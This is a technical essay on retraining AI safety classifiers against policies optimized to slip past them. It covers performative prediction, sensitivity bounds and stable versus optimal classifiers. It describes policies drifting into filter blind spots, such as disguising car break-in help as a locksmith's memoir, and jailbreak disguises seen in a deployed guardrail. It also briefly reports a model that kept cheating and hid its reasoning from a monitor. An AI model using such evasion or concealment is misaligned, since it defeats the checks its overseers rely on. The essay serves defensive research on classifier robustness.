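# Retraining safety classifiers against a policy that is optimized against them: convergence, cycles and escalation

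## The retraining loop and its parts

A safety classifier is a learned model that gives each output of an AI system a harm score. Operators use the score to block outputs above some threshold, and developers use it in training to penalize the model for outputs with high scores. The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from rewards). Safety classifiers, which the industry mostly calls guardrails or guard models, tend to be small. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention sizes of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, compared with much larger production models. They keep the two separate because updating the large model's safety behaviour is expensive, and a separate filter offers a second line of defence when that behaviour fails.

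A classifier that is easy to retrain will be retrained often. A policy optimized against a classifier changes what it writes. Developers label the new outputs and retrain the classifier on them, and then the policy changes again, so each classifier shapes the data used to train the next one. This loop may converge, cycle, or continue while requiring more and more resources.

### One round

Suppose a chat assistant has a classifier that blocks requests for help breaking into somebody else's car. The developers trained the first version on blunt questions and blunt answers. A round begins when they freeze the classifier's parameters, θₜ, and deploy it.

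Next the policy adapts. Suppose the developers train it to please users and subtract a penalty for harm. For an answer y to a prompt x, training then pushes up the quantity

reward(x, y) − λ · harm(x, y) − τ · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how heavily the harm score counts against the reward. The last term is the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities π have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, usually the same model before this training began. A large KL weight τ keeps the policy close to its old habits, and a small one lets it roam. In the example it roams as far as the reminiscences of a retired locksmith, which contain the same instructions, please the same users and get a low harm score.

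Someone must then decide which of the new outputs really are harmful. The verdict that counts as correct is the ground-truth label. With labels in hand, the developers retrain the classifier to the minimum loss on the new data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here z is an output with its label, ℓ is the loss (a number that grows with the classifier's error), and the distribution map D gives D(θₜ), the distribution of labelled outputs that arises while classifier θₜ is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) named this procedure repeated risk minimization in *Performative Prediction*. The new classifier flags locksmith stories, probably including some harmless ones, and the next round starts from that classifier.

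Labelling is the expensive part of the retraining loop, so experiments seldom use human labellers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) replaces them with a "gold" model of 7 billion parameters, while the models being retrained have only 70 or 160 million. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from examples with known labels, has a generator rewrite them, and gives each rewrite the label of its original. Both shortcuts are reasonable, but neither provides ground truth. A rewrite can lose what made the original harmful, and the classifier then trains on a false label. The gold model has systematic errors of its own, which more rounds of retraining will not correct.

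### Who does the adapting

The loop comes in three versions, which differ in what stands in the policy's place.

In the version just described, developers train the policy with the classifier's score in its reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does this with Qwen3-4B, a language model of 4 billion parameters, using a guard model's verdicts as the reward. The report warns that a policy with no other objective may learn to refuse every query, since a refusal is always safe, so the training also rewards helpfulness and discourages refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a reward between 0 and 1, calculated by dividing the guard model's probability for the word "safe" by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". This reward changes with every small shift in the guard's confidence, even when the verdict stays the same.

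These two cases cover only the policy's half of a round. Wolf and his co-authors ran the whole loop, but with a reward model (a learned score of how much people would like an answer) in place of the classifier. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimized a policy against it. A reward model has a broader job than a safety classifier, but it has the same role in the loop because developers optimize a policy against it and then retrain it using the resulting answers. In this version, the developers control both the policy and the reward model, so they can raise τ, restart the policy from its reference, or stop.

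The second version replaces the working policy with an attacker model that developers train solely to find the classifier's errors. This is automated red-teaming, where red-teaming means deliberately searching for cases in which a system fails. Training the classifier on those failures is called adversarial training. In the loop that Deng and colleagues built, the attacker is a generator that rewrites a labelled example in a chosen language. Its reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so the reward is highest where the classifier is most wrong. The generator's next update uses rewrites that fooled the classifier as preferred examples and rewrites that the classifier caught as dispreferred ones. Each round, the loop also adds the rewrites that fooled the classifier to its training set and retrains it from scratch on the enlarged set.

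*WARD* (2026), a defence for AI agents that browse the web, has the same two-part structure. An inner loop rewrites attacks, with up to five attempts per starting example, until it has collected ten per platform or web address that get past the current guard. An outer loop then updates the guard on these attacks.

An attacker like Deng's generator is rewarded only for outputs that fall in the classifier's blind spots, whereas a policy with another task, like the car assistant, drifts into a blind spot only if users happen to approve of the outputs there. Attacker training should therefore find more classifier errors per hour of computing, but the attacker's success rate can't show whether a working policy would have exploited the same errors.

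In the third version, the adversaries are outside users rather than a trained model. When a deployed filter blocks a request, they try another wording. Ming and colleagues describe a case from the Chinese company Sangfor, whose 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail went through six live rounds of updating. They report that the system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about 2 hours of human effort, where the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Within two months it closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without a human taking over, although people still confirm each threat before a round begins. From 30 or more confirmed examples, the system generates about 4,000 synthetic ones, half harmful and half benign, and weights them towards the cases that the deployed guardrail gets wrong. The deployed classifier therefore affects its successor's training data both through users, who reword their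 requests in response to it, and through its errors, which determine which synthetic examples are emphasised.

### Experiments in which the judge never changes

In much of the published work on co-evolving attack and defence, by contrast, the answering model is the defender that learns, and the judge that decides who won stays fixed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to play both attacker and defender, while a separate reward model or safety classifier scores the exchange. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that trains against a population of defenders, which are also language models and must resist the attack and finish their task. *PIPETTE* (2026) treats prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material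 that the model reads, and it too uses successful attacks as training data for the answering model. Of the five red-teaming frameworks that *ARES* (2026) compares, three repair only the policy, one repairs only the reward model, and ARES itself repairs both.

Evidence from such games applies to safety classifiers only by analogy. Some of it probably carries over, such as how fast an attacker finds new openings after each patch, or whether training against many opponents works better than training against one. But an answering model can escape an attack by refusing or answering differently, while a classifier can only change its verdict. The larger difference is that in the car example, each new round is meant to correct the judge's errors. If the judge stays fixed and wrongly accepts locksmith stories as safe, a defender that tells them will always be scored as safe, and the training curves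 won't reveal the error.

### Shift that the classifier causes

In machine learning, distribution shift means that data stop resembling the training data. Most of it would happen whatever the classifier did. For example, when a carmaker releases a new keyless entry system, users start asking about it. Other shifts are caused by the classifier. Locksmith reminiscences appear because the filter blocks blunt answers and lets stories pass. The test for telling the two kinds apart is whether the data would have changed in the same way under a different classifier, or under none.

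Perdomo and colleagues use the word performative only for predictions that influence what they aim to predict. They contrast this with concept drift, the older and broader study of shift from any source. In their framework, the deployed model determines the distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, concede that data change for many reasons but defend the restriction for its simplicity. Another advantage of the restriction is that retraining may find a classifier whose own data give no reason to change it. If the data shift independently of the classifier, retraining can at best keep up.

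A safety classifier mostly affects which texts the policy produces, not whether a given text is harmful. Instructions for opening a locked car are as harmful after retraining as before, though the policy may produce fewer of them or disguise more of them. In bank lending, a standard example in this literature, the prediction also changes the label, because a high predicted risk of default leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

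The Sangfor deployment appears to have contained both kinds of shift. Three of its six rounds addressed new disguises for familiar harms, namely rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play, and mathematical notation. The other three addressed plainly worded requests involving harms the guardrail had never covered, including help with gambling. Disguises suggest a response to filters and new topics suggest changes unrelated to them, but these categories match the causes only roughly. Sangfor's staff gathered the disguises partly from preprints and security forums, so many of them presumably arose in response to other companies' filters. The system's monitoring can't identify the cause either, because it flags groups of conversations that lie far from the training data, regardless of what put them there.

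A second consequence is that a new classifier can lower its loss in two ways. It can classify the present data better, which is learning in the ordinary sense, or it can push the data towards something easier to classify, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. For a safety filter, steering could be the best possible result if the policy stops helping with car theft altogether. But the policy could also move to outputs on which the classifier scores well for reasons that have little to do with harm.

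### Where the idea comes from

People worried about self-defeating predictions long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because publishing a forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with a short mathematical argument, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell. If the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. This is because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. The argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps correcting the last error will reach it.

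Computer scientists approached the loop by studying attacks. Early adversarial training, which Wallace and colleagues trace to work from 2014 and 2017 on small image classifiers, alternates between altering images so that the classifier errs and training the classifier on the altered images. Later work used language models as the attacker. In 2020 Perdomo and co-authors introduced performative prediction, which treats retraining as a process that may reach an equilibrium, whereas practitioners had mostly seen it as a tedious effort to keep up. They showed that the framework includes, as a special case, strategic classification, the study of people who alter their own data to get a better verdict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) includes adversarial attacks in the same framework.

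In a 2025 appendix, Wolf and colleagues explicitly linked performative prediction to training language models. A reward model with parameters φ induces a distribution D(φ) of prompts and answers, because the answers come from a policy optimized for that reward model. Iterated training therefore simulates performative prediction, and the 2020 convergence theorem applies if its assumptions hold. Wolf and colleagues doubt one of these assumptions, that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the data.

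### Settling, cycling, escalation

Retraining settles when successive classifiers differ by less and less, until another round returns the same one. It cycles when the sequence returns to earlier classifiers. The car filter would cycle if its developers trained only on the newest outputs. The classifier would learn to catch locksmith stories but stop catching blunt answers, the policy would go back to blunt answers, and two rounds later the stories would return. Retraining escalates when rounds keep raising effort, cost or false alarms on either side without reaching a stable point. For example, the filter might end up blocking half of all questions about cars while the policy hides its instructions ever more elaborately. Settling means only that the classifier's parameters have stopped changing. The settled classifier can still be worse than another that the developers might have deployed,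 and it can let harmful outputs through at a steady rate.

Real runs don't always fit one of these descriptions. *FORK* (2026) updates an attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each, and then tests every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. The guardrail's gains came early. After that, the average share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within five attempts stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The share of harmless tasks completed with no attacker present stayed between 81.5% and 85.6% for all versions, so false alarms did not escalate. Yet each new attacker did better than its predecessor against the current guardrail, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The attacker and guardrail may still have been adapting to each other while the average stayed roughly level. The attacker's gains could also be noise, since the comparison rests on 65 training pairs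 and 1.6 points is about one pair.

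## How strongly an optimized policy responds to the classifier

Whether retraining settles depends heavily on how far the policy moves for a given change in the classifier. Suppose the developers of the car assistant retrain their filter and its scores barely change. If the assistant's answers also barely change, the next round's training data will resemble the last round's, and the loop may settle. If the assistant instead switches to an entirely different style of answer, the next filter must learn from unfamiliar data, and the loop is much less likely to settle.

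### Measuring the response

Perdomo and colleagues require the distribution map D to stay fixed, so that deploying the same classifier θ at two different times produces the same data distribution D(θ). They don't require developers to know the map. Developers can deploy a classifier and sample the outputs, but they usually can't predict what data a classifier would produce before they deploy it.

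To measure how far D moves, Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth spread over the space of possible outputs. Reshaping one pile into another takes work, counted as the amount of earth times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁ is the least work that suffices. If 3% of the assistant's answers turn from blunt instructions into locksmith stories, and the two kinds lie 2 units apart, W₁ is 0.06. The map is ε-sensitive if every pair of classifiers θ and θ′ satisfies

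W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. The sensitivity ε is the smallest number for which this holds. Mathematicians call a map with a finite ε Lipschitz. Such a map has no sudden jumps, though it may be very steep.

Texts have no natural distance between them, so we have to choose one. A common method uses a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. A simpler but cruder method sets the distance between any two different texts to 1. W₁ is then the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move.

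In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of bank lending, applicants can alter some of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, at a cost of 1/(2ε) times the square of the change. An applicant who weighs this cost against a lower predicted risk of default shifts each alterable feature by −ε times the classifier's weight on it. A larger ε lowers the cost and strengthens the reaction. A KL penalty similarly discourages a language model from changing during training, and the model's reaction also has a formula.

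### The policy that training aims for

Classifier θ gives answer y on prompt x a harm score s_θ(x, y), and the reward after the penalty is u_θ(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ·s_θ(x, y). The policy is trained to maximize the average of u_θ minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the reward at the end of an answer and spread the KL penalty over its tokens. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can treat a complete answer as a single choice.

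The best possible policy is then

π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(u_θ(x, y)/τ) / Z_θ(x)

where Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for u_θ and substitute the result into the training objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

τ · log Z_θ(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_θ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_θ, so π_θ is the unique maximizer.

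The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's answers. An answer that the reference policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, and the classifier affects the others only through the factor exp(−λ·s_θ/τ). The optimal policy also determines the distribution map if prompts come from the same source regardless of the classifier and labellers apply the same standard in every round. A sample from D(θ) is then a prompt from that source, an answer drawn from π_θ and the correct label.

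### A bound on the sensitivity

We can use the formula to bound ε. We derived the bound below from standard results, and it is not a published theorem. It uses two constants. L is the most that any output's harm score can change per unit change in θ, and R is the diameter of the data space, the largest distance between two labelled outputs.

Move from θ to θ′ in a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1, and follow the average of some quantity f over the policy's answers to one prompt. As the scores change, an answer gains probability if its exponent u_θ/τ rises faster than the policy's average exponent, and loses probability if it rises more slowly. Differentiating the formula for π_θ gives

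d/dt (average of f) = −(λ/τ) · Cov(f, ṡ)

where ṡ is the rate at which an answer's harm score changes, and Cov is the covariance under the current policy. If every score rises by the same amount, the covariance is zero and the policy stays where it is.

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity confined to an interval is at most half the interval's length. If f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between outputs, its values span at most R, so its standard deviation is at most R/2. The rate ṡ lies between −L‖θ − θ′‖ and +L‖θ − θ′‖, so its standard deviation is at most L‖θ − θ′‖. The average of f therefore changes at a rate of at most λRL‖θ − θ′‖/(2τ). Since t covers an interval of length 1, the total change has the same bound.

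The last step uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a standard theorem which equates W₁ with the largest difference in averages that any such f can show between two distributions. Averaging over prompts preserves the limit, so

ε ≤ λRL / (2τ)

A theorem in *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) also implies this bound. It covers policies that receive an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many actions, with weight α. If the rewards change by at most Δ, the share of probability that moves is at most Δ/(2α) times a factor that accounts for later rewards. This factor is 1 when a complete answer is treated as a single choice. A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed reward for answers that the reference policy favours, and the fixed reward cancels when comparing two classifiers. Since no probability moves farther than R, setting α = τ and Δ = λL‖θ − θ′‖ gives λRL/(2τ)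 again.

### A score gap of 0.1

Suppose that λ = 1 and the assistant has only two phrasings, the blunt answer and the locksmith story, which are equally likely under the reference policy and please users equally. While the classifier scores them equally, each has a probability of 0.5. If retraining then raises the blunt answer's score by 0.1, the probability of the blunt answer falls to 1/(1 + exp(0.1/τ)). This is 0.475 at τ = 1, 0.27 at τ = 0.1, and about 0.00005 at τ = 0.01. The same correction to the classifier therefore reduces blunt answers slightly at τ = 1 and nearly eliminates them at τ = 0.01.

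An example with two phrasings also shows that the bound can't be improved in general. If one phrasing's score rises while the other's falls at the same rate, a policy that starts from an even split moves at exactly the rate λRL/(2τ). The policy moves more slowly once one phrasing dominates, and it can never move more than all of its probability. A large ε therefore mostly means that the policy is sensitive to small classifier changes near a tie, which are the changes that matter when a loop is close to settling.

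Raising τ would flatten the policy's response to the classifier, but it would also weaken the classifier's influence, because both depend on λ/τ. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and developers want to make a clearly harmful answer 1,000 times less likely relative to an equally pleasing harmless one. They need λ/τ to be at least 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and the bound on ε is then about 3.5·RL. A further factor of 1,000 adds another 3.5·RL to the bound.

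The bound is a more reliable guide to how sensitivity scales with λ and τ than to its actual size, because L is hard to know. L is 1 if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and the feature vector has length at most 1. It may be far larger in a deep network whose weights all change, since a small change in an early layer passes through every later one. For some attacker models there may be no finite L. For example, the logarithmic reward that Deng and colleagues give their generator doubles when the classifier's probability for the correct label falls from 0.001 to 0.000001.

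### Support from work on privacy

Research on privacy supports the idea of a bounded response. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one entry in a dataset changes the probability of any output of an algorithm by at most a factor e^κ, so the output reveals little about that entry. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that a KL penalty provides this guarantee without any added noise. If changing an entry shifts the reward of any answer by at most Δ, an answer drawn from the optimal policy satisfies the guarantee with κ = 2Δ/τ. This is because each answer's weight exp(u/τ) changes by at most a factor e^(Δ/τ), as does the total Z by which the formula divides it, so their ratio changes by at most e^(2Δ/τ). The result holds for every reference policy.

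The same argument applies when the shift comes from retraining instead of one data entry. Δ is then at most λL‖θ − θ′‖, so each answer's probability changes by at most a factor of exp(2λL‖θ − θ′‖/τ). In the example with two phrasings, this limit is a factor of 1.22 at τ = 1, and the actual changes are factors of about 1.05. At τ = 0.01 the limit is a factor of 485 million, which is valid but too large to be useful.

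For safety, this form of the bound has an advantage over W₁ because it limits the factor by which each answer's probability can change, even for rare answers. If one output in a million is harmful, such outputs could become a hundred times more common while W₁ hardly changed, because so little probability would have moved.

Zhang and colleagues also trace how changes in the human labels affect the policy through the reward model. They assume a linear reward model and n labelled comparisons that cover every direction of the feature space well enough. Changing one label then gives a κ proportional to 1/(nτ), so more data can partly make up for a small KL weight. However, a retraining round replaces many labels at once, and it is hard to check whether a set of texts covers the feature space well enough.

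### The case against a bounded response

The doubt that Wolf and colleagues raise in their appendix is about this response. They train their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in many small steps and limits the size of each. Because the optimal policy can change significantly when the reward model changes slightly, they call the map "generally not ε-sensitive". They give no proof or measurement, and they add that adjustments might bring the loop close to the conditions of the 2020 convergence theorem.

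Without a KL penalty, the argument is right. Xu considers a policy that divides its probability equally among m answers that share the highest reward. An arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only best answer, and the policy then gives it all the probability. A share of (m − 1)/m moves at once, and no finite ε can bound such a jump. Xu expects ties to be common in language, especially when the reward is pass or fail, because many different texts then earn the same reward.

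For an exact optimum with any τ above zero, the bound λRL/(2τ) is finite, so the claim is too strong. But Wolf and colleagues set τ, the KL weight, to 0.0001. The reward model supplies the whole reward in their loop, so λ is effectively 1 and the bound is 5,000·RL. The convergence theorem requires ε to be small enough that ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, where β and γ describe the shape of the loss, and a bound as large as 5,000·RL is very unlikely to guarantee that. Their doubt about convergence is therefore still justified, but because the map is very steep, not because it is discontinuous. Developers can reduce the steepness by raising τ.

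Real training also stops short of the optimum. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the exact formula requires a sum over all possible answers, which is hard to compute for a language model, so developers have to approximate. Suppose that every training run ends within a distance δ of the optimal policy's distribution. The triangle inequality then gives

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖ + 2δ

The term 2δ doesn't shrink as the classifiers become more similar. Even two runs against the same classifier can produce different policies, which Xu attributes to random batches and noisy gradient steps. So Wolf and colleagues are right, strictly speaking, that a map that includes PPO training isn't ε-sensitive. If δ is small, however, the failure is mild, and the classifiers would probably approach a small region and then move around within it.

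With a KL weight of 0.0001, δ may not be small. The exact optimum would put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and each run's 6,000 PPO steps probably end well before the policy gets there. If so, the number of steps limits the policy more than the KL penalty does, and the formula describes a policy that training approaches but doesn't reach.

The KL penalty used in practice also differs from the textbook version. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes how developers estimate the penalty from sampled answers and often clip the logarithm of π/π_ref so that rare extreme samples don't destabilize training. Clipping changes the objective, and more data won't remove the difference. It also weakens the argument that the policy's response to the classifier is bounded. Once an answer passes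 the clipping limit, its penalty per sample stays the same however much more probable it becomes. The KL penalty therefore has almost no effect on how the policy divides probability among such answers, and when two of them have equal reward, a small change in the classifier can move the policy abruptly from one to the other.

Xu trained a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters against three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. Two versions whose training differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model scored very differently on several safety and human-values tests unlike the training data. For a third version, Xu left out about 200 training prompts that annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal, and it also differed markedly from the first. Xu takes this as strong evidence that the map is brittle, but a comparison of single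 runs can't separate the effect of the modification from ordinary variation between runs. Nor can ε be calculated from a modification described only as "slight".

Sensitivity also doesn't measure the direction of the response. A shift from blunt answers to refusals may have the same W₁ as a shift from blunt answers to locksmith stories. In a 2025 experiment that Xu discusses, Baker and co-workers penalized a model when a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but disguised its reasoning so that the monitor missed it. A smaller ε would have weakened that response without making it more honest.

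### Blocking thresholds

The bound assumes that the policy responds to a graded score, but a deployed filter usually blocks everything above a threshold. A policy trained on the filter's decisions receives a penalty of λ for a blocked answer and none otherwise. If retraining moves an answer's score from just below the threshold to just above it, the penalty jumps from 0 to λ, however small the move. The answer's odds relative to an unblocked one then fall by a factor of exp(λ/τ). No finite L describes this penalty, so the bound no longer applies.

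Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example of a map with a threshold. All the data sit at 1 while θ is below one half, and at 0 once θ reaches one half. This map is not ε-sensitive for any finite ε, and no classifier is stable on it. A language model's outputs would normally respond less abruptly. If the policy spreads its probability over thousands of answers with widely scattered scores, a small retraining step moves only a few of them across the classifier's threshold, so the distribution hardly changes.

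Optimization may well remove that spread. If users prefer more explicit answers, the policy gains by getting as close to the threshold as it can, and much of its probability may end up on answers that the next small correction will block. Developers can reduce the problem by training on a graded score, as *ThinkSafe* does, even if operators block by verdict. Outside users don't get a graded score because they see only whether the filter blocked them.

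### Policies with a history

A distribution map gives one distribution for each classifier, regardless of which classifiers came before. Developers come close to this if they restart the policy from the reference model in every round. They may prefer to continue from the last checkpoint (the model saved after the previous round) to reuse earlier computation. The starting point makes no difference if the KL penalty still refers to the original reference policy and training reaches its optimum. If training stops early, the new policy still depends partly on the old one.

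History matters more when the reference policy moves as well. Wolf and colleagues test a method that starts each round from a blend of the last round's starting point and its result, and that measures the KL penalty from this new start. At one extreme of the method, the new start is simply the last result. If every round then reaches its optimum, substituting the formula for the optimal policy into itself shows that after k rounds

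π_k(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp((u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k)/τ)

where u₁ to u_k are the penalized rewards under the successive classifiers. The policy responds to the sum of all the classifiers so far. In the example with two phrasings, a gap of 0.1 at τ = 1 reduces the blunt answer's probability to 0.475 after one round. If the gap persists, the probability is 0.27 after 10 rounds and about 0.00005 after 100, exactly as if the developers had divided τ by the number of rounds. The KL penalty now limits how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up. Against an unchanging classifier, the policy eventually concentrates on the highest-reward answers, as it would with no penalty at all.

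Past mistakes persist in the same way. Suppose an early classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about car keys, and the policy almost stops answering them. A corrected classifier stops adding to the penalty, but the accumulated penalty stays in the policy until later rewards offset it. The same classifier can therefore induce one distribution in round 2 and another in round 20, so D(θ) is no longer well defined. Wolf and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. Policies that kept training from their last state drifted further and further from the original model and often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

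Describing such a loop requires tracking the classifier and the policy together, and the loop is at rest only when a round changes neither. Restarting the policy from the reference model restores a proper distribution map but discards any useful behaviour the policy had learned. Developers can't restart outside users, who remember and share the wordings that worked, and no KL weight limits how far their behaviour shifts in a round.

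## What a stable classifier is, and why it may not be safe

If developers restart the policy from its reference model in every round, each classifier has its own data distribution D(θ). An average loss then depends on two classifiers, the one being tested and the one that was in force when the data arose. Perdomo and colleagues call this quantity the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ′), for z drawn from D(θ)

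Here θ is the classifier that produces the data, and θ′ is the classifier tested on that data. The values of DPR(θ, θ′) form a table with a row for every classifier that could be deployed and a column for every classifier that could be tested. Retraining picks the lowest entry in the current row. The loss that operators incur after deployment is on the diagonal, where both classifiers are the same, and is called the performative risk, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

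A classifier is performatively stable if its diagonal entry is the lowest in its row, and performatively optimal if its entry is the lowest on the diagonal:

θ_PS minimizes DPR(θ_PS, θ) over all θ
θ_PO minimizes DPR(θ, θ) over all θ

Retraining returns a stable classifier unchanged, so a loop that has settled has reached one. An optimal classifier never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but neither property implies the other. (In game theory, stability resembles a Nash equilibrium and optimality a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and anticipates the reply.)

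Both definitions rank classifiers by loss, but safety depends on an absolute level, such as the miss rate (the share of all outputs that are harmful and pass the classifier). A classifier can have the lowest loss in its row, or on the whole diagonal, and still have an unacceptable miss rate.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the gap between stability and optimality. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and gives heads a probability of ½ + θx. The true probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx, where μx is the bias the coin would have without the forecast and εθx is the effect of the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

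If an earlier forecaster φ produced the data, the average loss of θ is

DPR(φ, θ) = ¼ − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ²

The minimum is at θ = μ + εφ, so retraining sets θ to that value. A stable forecaster satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε). The optimum comes from setting φ = θ before minimizing. The performative risk is then ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is minimized at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a forecaster that ignores the feedback starts at θ = 0.2, and retraining moves θ to 0.25, then 0.2625, and on towards the stable value of 0.267. When x is +1, the stable forecaster gives heads a probability of 76.7%, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal forecaster has θ = 0.4. It predicts 90% when the true figure is 80%, yet its average loss is 0.170, against 0.179 for the stable one. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss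 by more than the ten-point error raises it.

Retraining can't reveal this because, on the stable forecaster's data, switching to θ = 0.4 raises the loss from 0.179 to 0.197. The loss falls to 0.170 only after the coin's bias has changed in response to the new forecaster. If somebody deploys 0.4, the next retraining returns it to 0.3.

An optimal safety classifier might likewise score borderline outputs as more harmful than they are to drive the policy away from them. That could reduce harm, but the scores would no longer be accurate estimates of it.

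### A region that the classifier cannot divide

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the car assistant's classifier can't distinguish locksmith stories that contain working instructions from those that don't, so it must pass them all or flag them all. While it passes them, the policy writes 100 stories a day, 10 of them harmful. When it flags them, the policy refuses the 10 harmful requests but keeps writing the 90 harmless stories, because some users only want a memoir.

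The table shows each verdict's daily loss on the data that each verdict induces. A false alarm always adds 1 to the loss. A miss adds 1 in the middle columns and 20 in the last two.

| Verdict in force | Harmful stories | Harmless stories | Passing, miss costs 1 | Flagging, miss costs 1 | Passing, miss costs 20 | Flagging, miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 200 | 90 |
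| Flag | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If both kinds of error are weighted equally, passing is stable, because on the data it produces, its loss is 10 and flagging would have a loss of 90. Passing is also optimal, because its performative risk is 10 and that of flagging is 90. Retraining therefore no longer changes the classifier, and the loss can go no lower. But one story in ten still explains how to break into a car, and the classifier misses every harmful story in the region.

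Raising the penalty for each miss to 20, the obvious remedy, leaves no stable classifier. Passing the stories then incurs a total penalty of 200 on the data collected while they pass, so the retrained classifier flags them. The policy stops writing harmful stories, and the next day's data contain only 90 harmless ones. Flagging these produces only false alarms, so retraining goes back to passing them, and the policy resumes writing harmful stories. Retraining thus abandons flagging even though it is now the optimal verdict, with a total penalty of 90 against 200 for passing.

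Changing the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm does not fix this. Passing is stable while a miss counts for less than 9 false alarms, and above that neither verdict is stable. Flagging could be stable only if the harmless stories disappeared too. The region would then be empty, both verdicts would have zero loss, and the choice between them would depend on some tie-breaking rule in training.

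Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable classifier exists under fairly mild conditions. The set of possible parameters must be closed and bounded, the loss must be continuous and convex in θ, and the distribution map must have a finite sensitivity ε, however large. The example breaks these conditions because it allows only two verdicts and the policy jumps between them. Where no single classifier is stable, Farina and Perdomo (2026) use random mixtures of several in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*.

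Suppose instead that the classifier gives all locksmith stories one score s between 0 and 1, that developers use the score as a training penalty, and that the number of harmful stories falls smoothly as 10(1 − s). With a squared loss in which harmful stories count 20 times, retraining sets the next score to

200(1 − s) / (200(1 − s) + 90)

This returns the same score at s ≈ 0.52, and that point is stable, but 4.8 of the original 10 harmful stories remain. The optimal score, about 0.58, is slightly harsher because it accounts for the policy's retreat, and it leaves 4.2. Grading the score restores a stable point but doesn't make the assistant safe, because the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of story. Retraining the same model on more of them won't correct this.

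### How far apart stable and optimal classifiers can be

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal classifiers lie close together if three assumptions hold. The distribution map is ε-sensitive. The loss changes by at most L_z for each unit of distance that an output moves. And the loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that a classifier at distance d from the minimum has an average loss at least γd²/2 above it. Every stable classifier and every optimal one then satisfy

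‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the two classifiers. On the stable classifier's data, the optimal classifier's loss is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable classifier's. Switching to the optimal classifier's own data can reduce its loss by at most L_zεd, because the data move by at most εd. Its loss there can't exceed the stable classifier's loss on the stable classifier's data, or it wouldn't be optimal. So L_zεd must be at least γd²/2, and dividing by d gives the bound.

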